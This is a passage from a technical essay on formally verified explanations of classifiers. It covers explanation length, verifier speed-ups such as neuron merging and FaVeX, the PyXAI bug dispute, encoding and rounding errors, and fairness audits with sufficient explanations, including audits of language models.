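For text, the explanations became much longer. On IMDB film reviews, they kept 29% of the words when training replaced the rest with the mask token, and the label stayed the same in 98.1% of cases. When training replaced the rest at random, they kept 50% of the words, and the label stayed the same in 95.7% of cases. Training lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Anchors gave much shorter explanations, but masking the rest of the words usually changed the label.

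This approach can help someone who is about to build a model, but it can't explain the decisions of a model already in use, because retraining produces a different model.

### Whether the results are too long to read

The most practical objection to repair is that the resulting explanations can be too long for people to read. In the XPlainer study, minimal explanations contained on average 15% to 50% of a dataset's features, compared with 10% to 23% for Anchors' rules. One explanation for the *adult* dataset needed 11 of the 12 features. For one ten-word film review, La Malfa and colleagues found that the smallest explanation was the entire review, even though each word's embedding could change by only 0.1.

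Average explanation lengths for tabular data are less alarming than these cases. On *adult*, *lending* and *compas*, explanations average fewer than five features, which most people can read without difficulty. On *german* they average nine, which is harder to take in, but they could be as short on average as Anchors' rules only if they were no longer sufficient. Background knowledge can remove the extra conditions where they rule out only impossible inputs.

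For images, heuristic explanations can be longer than verified ones. In Wu and colleagues' tests on MNIST, explanations averaged 495 pixels for Anchors, 433 for LIME and 181 for VeriX. VeriX's were shorter partly because the perturbation radius was small, which let it leave out pixels that matter only for larger changes. A scattered set of 181 pixels may still be harder to interpret than a few large patches.

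Bassan and Katz divide an image into patches and search for a sufficient set of patches instead of pixels. If a set of patches suffices, so do all the pixels in it, so the guarantee still holds. The search also becomes much faster, and every run finished within the hour. But a patch has to stay if even one of its pixels is needed, so the explanations cover more of the image. On MNIST, the bound on their size relative to the smallest pixel explanation became 352% worse. Bassan and Katz found the patches easier to understand when they looked at examples, but they did not test this with other readers.

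*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* instead ranks the pixels within an explanation, highlighting those for which the verifier found a counterexample over those for which it ran out of time. For one MNIST digit, the full explanation covers much of the image, while the highlighted pixels are a small group that suggests how the digit could turn into another. A reader can start with this group, but the guarantee requires all the pixels in the explanation.

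## Limits of the checker: model size, timeouts and software errors

Repairing an explanation takes many verifier queries, and for a large model each query can take minutes or end without an answer. An answer can also be wrong, because the verifier works on a logical or arithmetic description of the model, and the program that generates this description may have bugs.

### Why large networks take so long

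Checking one set of features takes one query, but finding a minimal explanation takes about one query per feature, or about 784 for an MNIST digit and 1,024 for a 32-by-32-pixel colour image.

Each query can be slow. A verifier for ReLU networks starts by bounding the score of every class. If the ranges overlap, it picks a hidden unit whose input could be either positive or negative and considers the two cases separately. The unit is linear in each case, so the bounds get tighter. The verifier keeps splitting until it has settled every case or found a counterexample. Twenty undecided units can produce about a million cases, and 100 can produce about 10³⁰, though most searches end much earlier. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* points out that the difficulty depends mainly on how many units can switch between the two cases, and less on the number of weights.

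### Merging neurons and splitting them again

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan and colleagues speed up the queries by running most of them on a smaller network. Their toy example has three hidden units and the input (0, 1, 1). When the second and third inputs are fixed at 1, two of the units take values from 3 to 5 and the other from 6 to 7. If a single unit with a range from 3 to 7 replaces all three, class 1 scores between 12 and 28, and class 2 between 31 and 59. These ranges are wider than the original ones (15 to 22 and 46 to 55) but still don't overlap, so the two fixed inputs suffice for the merged network. They also suffice for the original network, because its scores always lie inside the wider ranges.

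If only the third input is fixed, the merged network's output ranges from 4 to 28 for class 1 and from 17 to 59 for class 2. These ranges overlap, so the check fails, but the merging may have caused the overlap. Separating the third hidden unit from the other two narrows the ranges to 8–22 and 37–55, which no longer overlap, so the third input alone is sufficient.

The example is simplified, and merging units this way is not safe in general. The full method removes the merged neurons and adds the range of values they could have contributed to the next layer. It handles each feature as follows:

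1. Merge neurons, free the feature, and check the merged network. For the first feature, about 10% of the neurons remain. Each later feature starts at the network size where the last check succeeded.
2. If the label cannot change, leave the feature free.
3. Otherwise, run the merged network's counterexample through the original network. If the label changes there too, the feature has to stay fixed.
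4. If the label does not change, split some of the merged neurons and check again, with another 10% of the original neurons each time, up to the full network.

If every query finishes, this gives the same explanation as testing the features in the same order on the original network. The table shows the average time per image. It also shows how many pixels remained in the explanation when Bassan and colleagues stopped both methods at a time limit.

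| Dataset | Original network (s) | With merging (s) | Time limit (s) | Pixels left, original | Pixels left, merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 208 | 122 | 100 | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,838 | 1,181 | 1,000 | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB | 23,504 | 10,235 | 10,000 | 502 | 231 |

Merging neurons cut the running time by 36% to 56%. It helped most on the GTSRB traffic signs, where an average query took 1.9 seconds with 10% of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90%. Explaining one traffic sign still took almost three hours. Anchors took 0.14 seconds, but few of its explanations were sufficient.

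Stopping early is safe because the features still fixed are always sufficient, but it makes the explanation longer. At the time limit, merging had roughly halved the extra length on MNIST and GTSRB.

Bassan and colleagues also tested a network from TaxiNet, an aircraft navigation system. Their method took 36 seconds per explanation, compared with the 8,815 seconds Wu and colleagues had reported for VeriX. The two studies used different verifiers, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to merging.

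### What an unanswered query does to an explanation

Most verifiers stop after a fixed time. If the verifier has not decided by then whether a feature can vary, the deletion procedure has to keep it. The resulting explanation is still sufficient, but some of its features may be unnecessary.

*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban) addresses this with an algorithm called FaVeX. FaVeX divides the features into three groups: those the verifier has proved can vary, those for which it has found a counterexample, and those it could not decide. It also leaves the undecided features free in later queries, whereas the standard procedure would fix them.

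The example is a small network for breast cancer data with nine features, whose values may each change by up to 0.6. The table shows what happens as each procedure tests the features in order.

| Feature | Standard procedure | FaVeX |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | can vary | can vary |
| 6 | counterexample, so fixed | counterexample, so fixed |
| 7 | no answer, so fixed | no answer, but left free |
| 8 | can vary | counterexample, so fixed |
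| 9 | no answer, so fixed | counterexample, so fixed |

The standard explanation contains features 6, 7 and 9, but does not show which one has a counterexample and which two the verifier could not decide. FaVeX returns 6, 8 and 9 as the main features and 7 as undecided. Fixing all four features guarantees the label, but fixing only 6, 8 and 9 might not guarantee it.

A counterexample for a feature in FaVeX does not prove that the explanation needs that feature. Feature 8 has a counterexample only because feature 7 was free to change at the same time. The standard run had already proved that 8 can vary when 6, 7 and 9 are fixed, so the four-feature explanation does not need 8. Including it also conflicts with the paper's formal definition, which requires that the verifier cannot free any listed feature while the others stay fixed. De Palma and colleagues accept that their explanations can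 be longer, but argue that they are more informative.

The tests used two convolutional networks, with a limit of 60 seconds per query. The larger network has about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters. The averages in the table cover ten images for the smaller network and only three for the larger one.

| ReLUs | Dataset | Method | Pixels in explanation | With counterexample | Undecided | Minutes |
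|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24,600 | MNIST | Standard | 248 | 0 | 248 | 45 |
| | | FaVeX groups | 255 | 160 | 94 | 10 |
| | CIFAR-10 | Standard | 461 | 0 | 461 | 150 |
| | | FaVeX groups | 462 | 210 | 252 | 19 |
| 230,000 | MNIST | Standard | 452 | 0 | 452 | 239 |
| | | FaVeX groups | 457 | 207 | 249 | 74 |
| | CIFAR-10 | Standard | 731 | 0 | 731 | 425 |
| | | FaVeX groups | 733 | 467 | 266 | 109 |

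Under the standard definition, the verifier found no counterexamples, even after seven hours on one image. It kept every pixel in those explanations because it could not decide whether the pixel was needed, so there is no evidence that the explanations are close to minimal. Leaving undecided pixels free gives the verifier more inputs in which to find a counterexample. A query ends as soon as the verifier finds one, which helps explain the shorter times.

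The results for the larger network are still modest. The explanations cover 58% of an MNIST image and 72% of a CIFAR-10 image, and on MNIST more than half of those pixels are undecided. Both networks were trained with a method designed to make robustness provable. A network of the same size with ordinary training would probably be harder to verify.

### Reusing work between queries

Consecutive queries often differ by only one feature, so a verifier that starts from scratch repeats much of its work. FaVeX saves the cases into which the verifier divided the last query and starts the next query from them. It also starts its search for a counterexample at the input that came closest to flipping the label last time, and changes only the newly freed feature. FaVeX was up to 13 times as fast as earlier search methods on networks with 20 ReLUs and up to 16 times as fast on networks with 100. Much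 of this gain came from the faster search for counterexamples.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that saves conclusions instead of cases. For example, if the verifier proves that no counterexample has unit 1 inactive and unit 2 active, that combination is a conflict. A SAT solver stores all the conflicts and, in later queries, rules out any case that contains one.

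A conflict remains valid only if the new query allows no inputs that the old one excluded. Conflicts from a query that frees 100 pixels can therefore be reused in a query that frees 50 of them, but not in one that frees 101. This suits a search that tests pixels in batches and then halves the batches, but not the plain deletion procedure, in which the set of free features keeps growing. FaVeX's saved cases do not have this restriction, because the verifier proves each of them again.

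Elsaleh and colleagues added the technique to Marabou, a neural network verifier, and tested it on three tasks, including finding minimal sufficient sets of features. It made verification up to 1.9 times as fast, but a few more undecided units in the network can cancel out this gain.

### The largest models a verifier can handle

Explanations that hold over the whole feature space are still limited to small neural networks. Marques-Silva (2026) writes in *Trustable Explainable AI* that he has seen no improvement since the first experiments in 2019. Recent progress has come from restricting the check to a neighbourhood of the input. Even with this restriction, according to De Palma and colleagues, earlier work found provably minimal explanations only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs.

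Experiments on tabular data use similarly small models. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), which computes a related kind of formal explanation for 21 datasets, uses networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 units. Its tree models have 50 trees per class, each with a maximum depth of three or four. The logical formulas for these trees already contain up to 102,611 clauses, and the time limit is five minutes per explanation.

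Listing every explanation of a prediction is much harder than finding one. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) tried to list every contrastive explanation of a random forest's predictions, which are majority votes among decision trees. The software library PyXAI finished in 42.6% of cases, and the paper's own method finished in 6.4%. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) translates a whole forest into a form that makes its explanations easier to list. This worked for forests of at least 50 trees on 12 of 19 datasets. A solver that fails at either task may still be able to check a single explanation of the same model. But even that is difficult for large ensembles of deep trees, and *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles* calls finding formal explanations for them a very challenging computational problem.

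Current language models are far beyond what the checker can handle. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 58,000 times as many as the largest network in the FaVeX experiments. Parameter counts understate the gap. A language model's attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input, so the model is not piecewise linear, even after splitting on ReLUs. A language model also runs its network again for every word or part of a word it writes, whereas an image classifier runs once. The text network that Bassan and colleagues explained in under a second was a small classifier, not a model that generates text.

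### The dispute over PyXAI

PyXAI computes formal explanations for decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. In *Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (2025), Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva tested whether its explanations meet the formal definitions. They counted how many of its supposedly minimal sufficient explanations were not sufficient, and how many were sufficient but not minimal. They did the same for contrastive explanations. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva also helped develop another tool, XPlainer.

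In their reply, *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, PyXAI's developers accept one of the criticisms. When a random forest with two classes has an even number of trees, the vote can be tied. PyXAI implemented its tie-breaking rule incorrectly, which made some of its explanations wrong.

For example, suppose a forest has two trees. One votes "yes" if a = 1, the other votes "yes" if b = 1, and a tie means "no". For a = 1 and b = 1, the forest predicts "yes", and both features are necessary for that prediction. If the explainer treats a tie as "yes", it will wrongly conclude that a = 1 is sufficient, even though the forest predicts "no" for a = 1 and b = 0.

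The developers say that insufficient explanations appear infrequent in the critics' results and would probably be rarer with more trees. They have since fixed the fault, but this kind of error is serious for a tool whose main advantage is its guarantee.

They reject most of the other criticisms, including the many cases where the critics found that an explanation was not minimal. They argue that PyXAI uses a different definition, building explanations from the conditions in the trees rather than from the instance's feature values. In their example, a forest approves a medication for patients who are over 5 and who are either no older than 30 or unvaccinated. One patient is 25 and unvaccinated. By the critics' definition, also used here, the only minimal explanation is the patient's age, because the forest approves every 25-year-old. PyXAI gives two explanations, "over 5 and not over 30" and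 "over 5 and unvaccinated". The critics would call the second one redundant because it adds vaccination although age is enough. But it also applies to an unvaccinated 50-year-old, while "age 25" does not.

This is a reasonable defence, because the two definitions are different and an explanation can be minimal under one but not the other. The developers add that some of the critics have argued for more general explanations. But someone who uses PyXAI to check whether a LIME explanation is redundant needs to know which definition PyXAI applies.

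The reply also attributes two incorrect contrastive explanations to a missing "domain theory", meaning rules that connect the conditions in the trees. PyXAI's *Coverage Reasons* gives the example that a value over 30 must also be over 20. Without such rules, a sufficient explanation may be longer than necessary but remains sufficient. The effect on contrastive explanations is worse, because they may name a change that never flips the prediction of any real input. The developers write that PyXAI gives correct answers in both cases when the user includes the domain theory, but a user who leaves it out can still get a wrong answer.

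### When the encoding doesn't match the model

The tie-breaking fault was an error in the description of the model, and PyXAI later had a similar problem. Boosted-tree models made with the XGBoost library add a starting value, the base score, to the sum of the tree scores. According to PyXAI's *Release Notes*, newer versions of XGBoost changed how they store this value. PyXAI then gave incorrect predictions and explanations for models from XGBoost versions later than 1.7.3, until PyXAI 2.0.0 corrected the problem.

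A base score can change the model's prediction. The three trees add up to 0.1642 for the salesman from the *adult* dataset, so the model predicts the higher income. If the model also had a base score of −0.3, it would predict the lower income, but with an encoding that left the base score out, the solver would still explain a prediction of the higher income.

Comparing the encoding's predictions with the model's on a few thousand inputs would probably expose an error like this, but would catch the tie-breaking fault only if some of those inputs produced ties.

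Encoding errors are more harmful when the verdict is "sufficient". Running a counterexample through the real model shows whether it is genuine, but no single run can confirm sufficiency, which is a claim about every allowed input.

Even a mathematically correct encoding can differ from the model as a computer runs it. Many solvers calculate with exact numbers, while models usually use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds every result to a fixed number of digits. Suppose three trees contribute 1, 0.00000001 and −1, and the model predicts "yes" if the sum is positive. The exact sum is 0.00000001, so the solver's result is "yes". A computer that keeps about seven digits rounds the sum of the first two numbers to 1, gets 0 after adding the third, and predicts "no". If it adds 1 and −1 first, it predicts "yes", so the prediction can depend on the order of addition.

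Rounding matters only when a score is very close to the decision boundary. The pit viper explanation that includes "tail" guarantees a lead of 0.0092, far more than rounding could change a sum of this size. But a verifier searches for the worst allowed input, which often lies near the boundary, and rounding errors accumulate over the many layers of a deep network. A cautious check would therefore require the original class to lead by more than the largest possible rounding error, instead of by any amount above zero.

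Verifiers can have rounding errors too. The verifier FaVeX uses computes its bounds on graphics processors and passes some queries to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program that De Palma and colleagues describe as a black box. A proof from such a verifier depends on the accuracy of all this software.

### Proofs that a second program can check

Solvers are complicated programs, and developers look for bugs in them by fuzzing, which means running them on many random formulas. Paxian and Biere (2026) describe how this exposes inconsistencies in SAT solvers. Fuzzing can't show that a solver is free of bugs.

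When a SAT solver reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, it can also output a proof trace, which gives more assurance about that individual answer. For example, a formula might have four constraints: "p or q", "p or not q", "not p or q", and "not p or not q". The first two imply p, because one of them would fail if p were false. The last two imply "not p" in the same way. The trace lists these two conclusions, which contradict each other. A second program can then check that each step follows from the earlier ones. Because it doesn't have to search for the proof, this program can be much simpler than the solver and easier to trust.

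For a neural network, the trace would have to record how the verifier split the problem into cases and why each case contains no counterexample. The second program would then check that the cases cover every possibility and recalculate the bounds in each.

A valid trace proves that the formula has no solution, but not that the formula describes the model. In the forest with two trees, the encoding has the wrong rule for ties, but the solver's deductions from it are valid, so the trace would pass. It would also pass if the encoding had a wrong base score or a missing condition. The encoding therefore needs a separate check, such as a proof that the program that writes it is correct. Marques-Silva mentions some work on certifying formal explainers, and writes that their guarantees matter only if people can check the software for bugs.

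## What a checked or unchecked explanation tells an auditor

An auditor may want to know whether a model relies on a feature that should not matter, such as race. Suppose a company's model predicts that a defendant will reoffend, and the company cites the defendant's age and prior convictions as the explanation. If a verifier has proved these two features sufficient, the auditor can conclude that changing only the defendant's race would not change the prediction. A record that differs only in race has the same age and prior convictions, so it must get the same label.

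Without the proof, the absence of race shows nothing, because the method may have missed a feature that the prediction needs.

### A recidivism example

A hypothetical model predicts "will reoffend" if a defendant is under 25 and either has prior convictions or belongs to racial group A. The table shows three defendants, all under 25.

| Defendant | Prior convictions | Group | Will reoffend? | Minimal explanations |
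|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | A | yes | "under 25, prior convictions"; "under 25, group A" |
| 2 | no | A | yes | "under 25, group A" |
| 3 | no | B | no | "no prior convictions, group B" |

For defendant 1, the explanation "under 25, prior convictions" is sufficient and leaves out race, so changing the defendant's race cannot alter the prediction. Changing defendant 2's race gives the record of defendant 3, and the prediction flips.

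Now suppose a heuristic method explains the first two predictions with "under 25" alone. Both explanations omit race, although it makes no difference for defendant 1 and decides the outcome for defendant 2. A solver would refute both explanations with defendant 3 as a counterexample. In the tests on *compas*, a recidivism dataset, 84% of Anchors' rules had a counterexample, so an auditor could not conclude anything about race from most of those rules, even if they omitted it.

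Finding race in an explanation can be just as uninformative, because a redundant explanation may include race even if the model ignores it. The explanation must be minimal for the presence of race to be evidence that the model uses it. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) prove two results about protected features, which are features that should not influence a decision. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features can change it, and they assume that every combination of feature values is possible.

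- A decision is biased exactly when each of its minimal explanations contains a protected feature.
- A model makes at least one biased decision exactly when some decision has a minimal explanation that contains a protected feature.

Their definition allows several protected features to change at once, which matters in one of their examples. A college admits applicants with good grades if they also passed an entrance exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Bob has good grades, failed the exam, and is a man from a rich hometown. The college would still admit him if only his gender or only his hometown were different, but would reject him if both were. An auditor who changed one protected feature at a time would wrongly clear this decision of bias.

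### What the proof leaves open

The proof for defendant 1 covers everyone under 25 with prior convictions and nobody else. His other minimal explanation, "under 25, group A", contains race, so by the second result the model must make a biased decision about someone. Defendants 2 and 3 are an example. Both of defendant 1's explanations are correct, so checking the first would not reveal the second.

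The altered record must also be an allowed input. If a verifier checked sufficiency only within a radius of 0.1, and the data code race as 0 or 1, changing race moves the record outside the checked region, so the proof does not apply.

Proxies are a more familiar problem. A model that uses postcodes instead of race may still treat racial groups differently, because many neighbourhoods are mostly of one race. "Under 25, lives in this postcode" could then be a sufficient explanation that leaves out race. Changing the defendant's race but not the postcode would not change the prediction, but that doesn't show that the model treats racial groups equally. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) makes the same objection to any definition of fairness that only forbids explicit use of protected features.

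Strict rules between features can completely hide a model's dependence on one of them. In *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, Cooper and Bousdira (2026) describe an adoption agency whose model uses three yes/no features: whether the child is the same race as the first parent, whether the child is the same race as the second parent, and whether the parents are the same race as each other. They treat only the last as protected, because using it could discriminate against mixed-race couples. The model approves an adoption if the child matches both parents, or if the child matches neither and the parents match each other.

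Among the families that can exist, the model approves every same-race couple and rejects every mixed-race couple. Yet for a family of one race, the only minimal explanation over the whole feature space is that the child matches both parents, which makes the decision look fair because it leaves out the protected feature. Whenever two of the three matches hold, the third must hold too, so no possible family differs from this one in the protected feature alone. Only for that reason can changing that feature alone not alter the decision.

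Cooper and Bousdira therefore apply Cooper and Amgoud's rule of dropping any explanation that a broader one covers. "The parents are of the same race" covers more families than "the child matches both parents", so only the first explanation remains, and Cooper and Bousdira judge the decision unfair.

Ignoring such rules can also make a fair model look biased. In another of Cooper and Bousdira's examples, a model has separate yes/no features for "male" and "female" and gives a bonus to anyone who is either and has met their goals. If an auditor changes "male" to "no" and leaves "female" at "no", the bonus disappears. But every employee in the example is one or the other, so that record describes nobody, and the bonus depends only on the goals. Datasets often encode race this way, with one column per group, so changing someone's race means changing two columns together.

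Finally, the proof does not guarantee that the model's confidence stays the same when race changes. By the formula that Chagas and colleagues use for boosted trees, a total score of 2 means 88% confidence and a score of 0.1 means 52%. A change of race could lower the score from 2 to 0.1 without refuting the explanation, but a judge who sees the percentage would get a very different impression of the defendant.

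### Auditors with access to the model

If the auditor has access to the model's internals and the model is small enough for a verifier, one query can determine whether a given explanation is sufficient. If the company told defendant 2 that "under 25" was the reason, the solver would return defendant 3 as a counterexample.

With the same access, an auditor can test directly whether race alone can change a decision. *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning* shows how to turn a fairness criterion into a yes-or-no question for a solver once the model has a logical encoding. For race, the query can contain two copies of the model, with inputs that match on every feature except race and predictions that must differ. If the solver finds no solution, changing race alone cannot change any of the model's decisions. Otherwise, it returns a pair such as defendants 2 and 3.

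According to Cooper and Bousdira, SAT solvers can still handle this test when rules link the features. Their own test, which would catch the adoption agency, has a much higher upper bound on its worst-case complexity. The two tests agree if no rule connects protected features to unprotected ones.

An auditor who can submit inputs but not see inside the model can also settle some questions. To find out whether race alone changes one defendant's prediction, the auditor can resubmit the record with each other value of race, which takes a handful of runs and no explanation. A sufficient explanation adds a guarantee for every matching record. The auditor can refute that guarantee by submitting inputs, but can rarely prove it. If 1,000 randomly chosen matching records all get the same label, the auditor can be 95% confident that the explanation fails on less than about 0.3% of records drawn in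 the same way, though Defendant 3 may still be among the exceptions.

### Auditors who only see decisions and explanations

The people a model judges usually have even less access to it, but they can compare the explanations they receive. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, tell a fictional story about two friends who apply to the same bank for a loan. The bank rejects Clive and explains that he is aged 30 to 45 and earns between 50,000 and 70,000. Bessie has just received the same explanation for her approval. Each friend is a counterexample to the other's explanation, and they found this out without any access to the model.

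Marques-Silva and Ignatiev add that similar situations occur up to 99.7% of the time for some datasets and models. That figure is the share of Anchors' rules on *german* that had at least one counterexample somewhere in the feature space. Two real applicants would probably encounter such a contradiction less often.

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many people would have to pool their information for an audit. The auditor receives the data, the model's decision and the provider's explanation for each of n randomly sampled people, and cannot query the model on other inputs. An explanation consists of a region around the person's data and a simple classifier that should match the model inside that region. For Anchors, the region is the set of inputs that satisfy the rule, and the simple classifier gives all of them the same label.

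The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations are bad. An explanation counts as bad if its simple classifier disagrees with the model on at least a fraction γ of the people in its region. To check this, the auditor needs other people from the same region, so the key quantity is the locality λ, the smallest share of the population that any explanation's region contains.

Suppose 10,000 applicants pool their data. If an explanation's region contains 5% of the population, about 500 of them fall inside it, which is enough for a good estimate. If the region contains one person in a million, there is only about a 1% chance that any other applicant falls inside it.

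Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that this obstacle is unavoidable. Let ε be the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances, one for the threshold γ and one for the estimated share of bad explanations. For any auditing method, there are a model and a set of explanations for which the estimate is wrong with a probability of at least one third whenever

n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε)),

where c₀ and c₁ are constants. For small ε, the required number of people therefore grows roughly as 1/λ. The result holds even for explanations as simple as Anchors' rules on numerical data. They also describe an auditing method that succeeds with a number of people proportional, apart from logarithmic factors, to

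1/ε₂² + 1/(λ γ² ε₁²),

where ε₁ is the tolerance for γ and ε₂ the tolerance for the share. This also grows as 1/λ, so locality largely determines how hard the audit is.

The region an explanation covers can be extremely small when there are many features. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres of similar size, and the model gives the middle sphere a different label from the other two. A linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either is wrong on at least a sixth of its region or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than a billionth of the data.

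Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect the same problem for LIME and gradient explanations of images. They also expect it for Anchors on images, where the region consists mostly of unrealistic composites. They think Anchors' rules can be audited when the data is a table with few features. Their analysis does not cover SHAP because its scores do not come with a region.

The lower bound describes the worst case, so some audits will need fewer people. But even a successful audit would prove less than a solver can. The audit estimates how often explanations fail on real people, which for Anchors means estimating their precision. The few exceptions could all be people of one race, so the auditor still could not infer that race made no difference.

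Providers have a reason to present their models favourably, and they can manipulate current explanation tools to get the explanations they want. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that, for complex models with many features, groups of users cannot detect such manipulation from decisions and explanations alone, even with a campaigning organisation's help. They see a third-party auditor with more access to the model as the only solution, and expect companies to resist publishing models they regard as valuable intellectual property. An auditor who can submit inputs avoids part of the difficulty by constructing records inside a small region instead of waiting for real people's records to fall there. The estimate then applies to the constructed records, which may differ from the real population.

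### Whether people understand correct explanations

A correct explanation is of little use to an auditor who misreads it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well people could predict an AI's decisions from explanations of varying correctness. Each of their 200 participants saw a series of line graphs and predicted whether the AI would assign each graph to class A or class B. A short section of every graph contained either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), and the rest varied randomly, with similar peaks and valleys. A heatmap over the graph marked the section that supposedly determined the decision, but did not show which class it indicated.

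The researchers varied correctness by shifting the heatmap sideways. At 85% correctness, for example, 85% of the highlighted area covered the right section and the rest covered irrelevant movement next to it. Each participant saw only one level of correctness. They practised on 20 graphs with feedback, predicted 20 more without it, and then described the pattern they thought the AI used. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

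| Correctness | Participants | Average accuracy | Described the right pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%, and the difference between 70% and 55% was negligible. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive because the data fit anything from no loss to a loss of 15 percentage points.

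Fully correct heatmaps did not guarantee understanding. With them, 23 of the 51 participants predicted at least 80% of the decisions, while many of the others stayed near chance. Only 12 of those 23 could describe the pattern.

Participants were also poor judges of their own understanding. When the explanations were 70% correct, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although hardly anyone could describe the pattern. With perfect heatmaps, 59% agreed. Their ratings correlated with accuracy only when the explanations were fully correct, and then only weakly to moderately. An auditor therefore shouldn't treat an explanation that seems to make sense as a sign that it is correct.

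"Correctness" in this study measures how much a highlighted region overlaps with the region known to matter, from 0% to 100%. Sufficiency is a yes-or-no property of a model over all allowed inputs, and a correctness score doesn't determine it. An 85% heatmap would be sufficient if the classifier used only the middle of the peak or valley, because the heatmap would still cover everything the classifier needed. If the classifier instead averaged the whole section, a large enough change to the uncovered part could flip the label, making the same heatmap insufficient.

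The study could not have tested sufficiency, because it used no real model. Baer and colleagues fixed the class of each graph when they generated it, which let them control correctness exactly but left nothing for a verifier to check. They also had no control group without explanations, so the low accuracy at 70% and 55% could mean either that those heatmaps were useless or that they misled people. The results suggest that proving an explanation sufficient would not be enough to make it understandable, though no participant saw an explanation with such a proof.

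### Heuristic explanations as leads

The best argument for using heuristic methods in audits is that an auditor can treat their output as leads to investigate. LIME and Anchors only query the model, so they need no logical encoding and work on models far too large for a verifier, and they are fast in many settings. Chagas and colleagues, who develop a formal alternative, grant that such methods may give useful insights into a model's behaviour.

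A heuristic explanation method can give an auditor useful leads even if it is often wrong. Suppose it suggests that race influenced 100 decisions, and half of these suggestions are mistaken. The auditor resubmits all 100 records with a different race and finds 50 predictions that change. Each change demonstrates a fault that anyone can confirm by running the two records through the model, without relying on the heuristic method. Similarly, the LIME explanation that exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on message headers gave researchers something specific to test, such as removing the headers and measuring the accuracy again.

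This argument supports using heuristic methods to find faults, but not to conclude that a model has none. An auditor cannot tell from the share of correct leads how many faults produced no lead. In the example, race might have influenced another 500 decisions that the method did not flag. An auditor who followed up only the top-ranked feature would have found no sign of discrimination in the race-based classifier that Slack and colleagues built to fool LIME.

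Marques-Silva and Ignatiev reject heuristic methods for high-risk and safety-critical uses. They cite the contradiction in the story of Bessie and Clive, where the same explanation fits both an approval and a refusal, so it gives neither applicant a reason for the decision. They also point out that these methods rely on training data to estimate which inputs are likely. Once a model is in use, that data may be unavailable or outdated, or may never have represented the real population. They conclude that when rigour matters, an explainer needs direct access to the model and the ability to reason about it.

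Marques-Silva has repeated this view in later work. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* says that neither model-agnostic methods nor Shapley values should be used where trust matters, especially if failure could be catastrophic. Marques-Silva (2024) calls using methods without guarantees in such domains "at best problematic", and the talk *Trustable Explainable AI* calls guarantees paramount when the stakes are high.

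These arguments are convincing when the explanation serves as the justification. A court or bank that gives someone an unproven explanation as the reason for a decision may be telling them something false, and most people cannot check it. The same applies to a company that offers anchors as evidence of legal compliance.

The arguments against heuristic explanations are weaker when an auditor treats the explanations as leads to test, since a wrong lead wastes only the time spent testing it. Excluding heuristic methods would also leave auditors of large models with fewer ways to decide what to test. In 2022 Marques-Silva and Ignatiev described the difficulty of encoding models in logic as more of a misconception than a real limitation, and pointed to rapid progress on speed. That is fair for decision trees and many tree ensembles, but not for large neural networks.

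### Audits of language models

No verifier can yet decide whether a set of words is sufficient for the output of a current language model, so the recent evidence on attribution methods for these models comes from indirect measures. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores the tokens of a prompt (words or parts of words) by their influence on a fixed response. It compares these scores with those of LIME, gradient methods and others on six language models and seven prompts. One of its four measures, called "sufficiency", is the weaker kind that depends on masking.

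Similar methods can give very different results on some tasks. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tests methods that rank a language model's internal components instead of the words in its prompt. Its main measure is how well the model performs a task with only the highest-ranked components. Two gradient methods did almost equally well on four tests of grammatical agreement, with scores from 1.10 to 1.27. On four arithmetic tasks, the method that uses a single gradient scored 0.14 on each, while the one that averages many gradients scored between 0.91 and 1.20. An auditor who had tested the single-gradient method only on grammar would not have known that it does badly on arithmetic.

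Other methods trace an output to the training documents that contributed to it, which could help an auditor find the source of a bad answer. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compares 12 of these methods on seven fine-tuned models and five tasks. Even methods based on the same approach showed only moderate functional alignment, so the choice of method may affect which documents an auditor investigates.

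None of these comparisons involved real audits or measured how often a lead from an attribution method uncovers a genuine fault. But auditors can follow up leads on a language model much as they would on any other model. For example, if a company uses a language model to screen job applications and an attribution method gives a high score to an applicant's first name, the auditor can change the name and resubmit the application.

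A language model's output is often partly random, so a different answer on the second run could be due to chance. The auditor can turn off the randomness, if the provider allows it, or run each version many times. If the model rejects the application in 50 of 100 runs with one name and 80 of 100 with another, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. This would be strong evidence that the name affects the decision, even if the attribution method's other scores were wrong.
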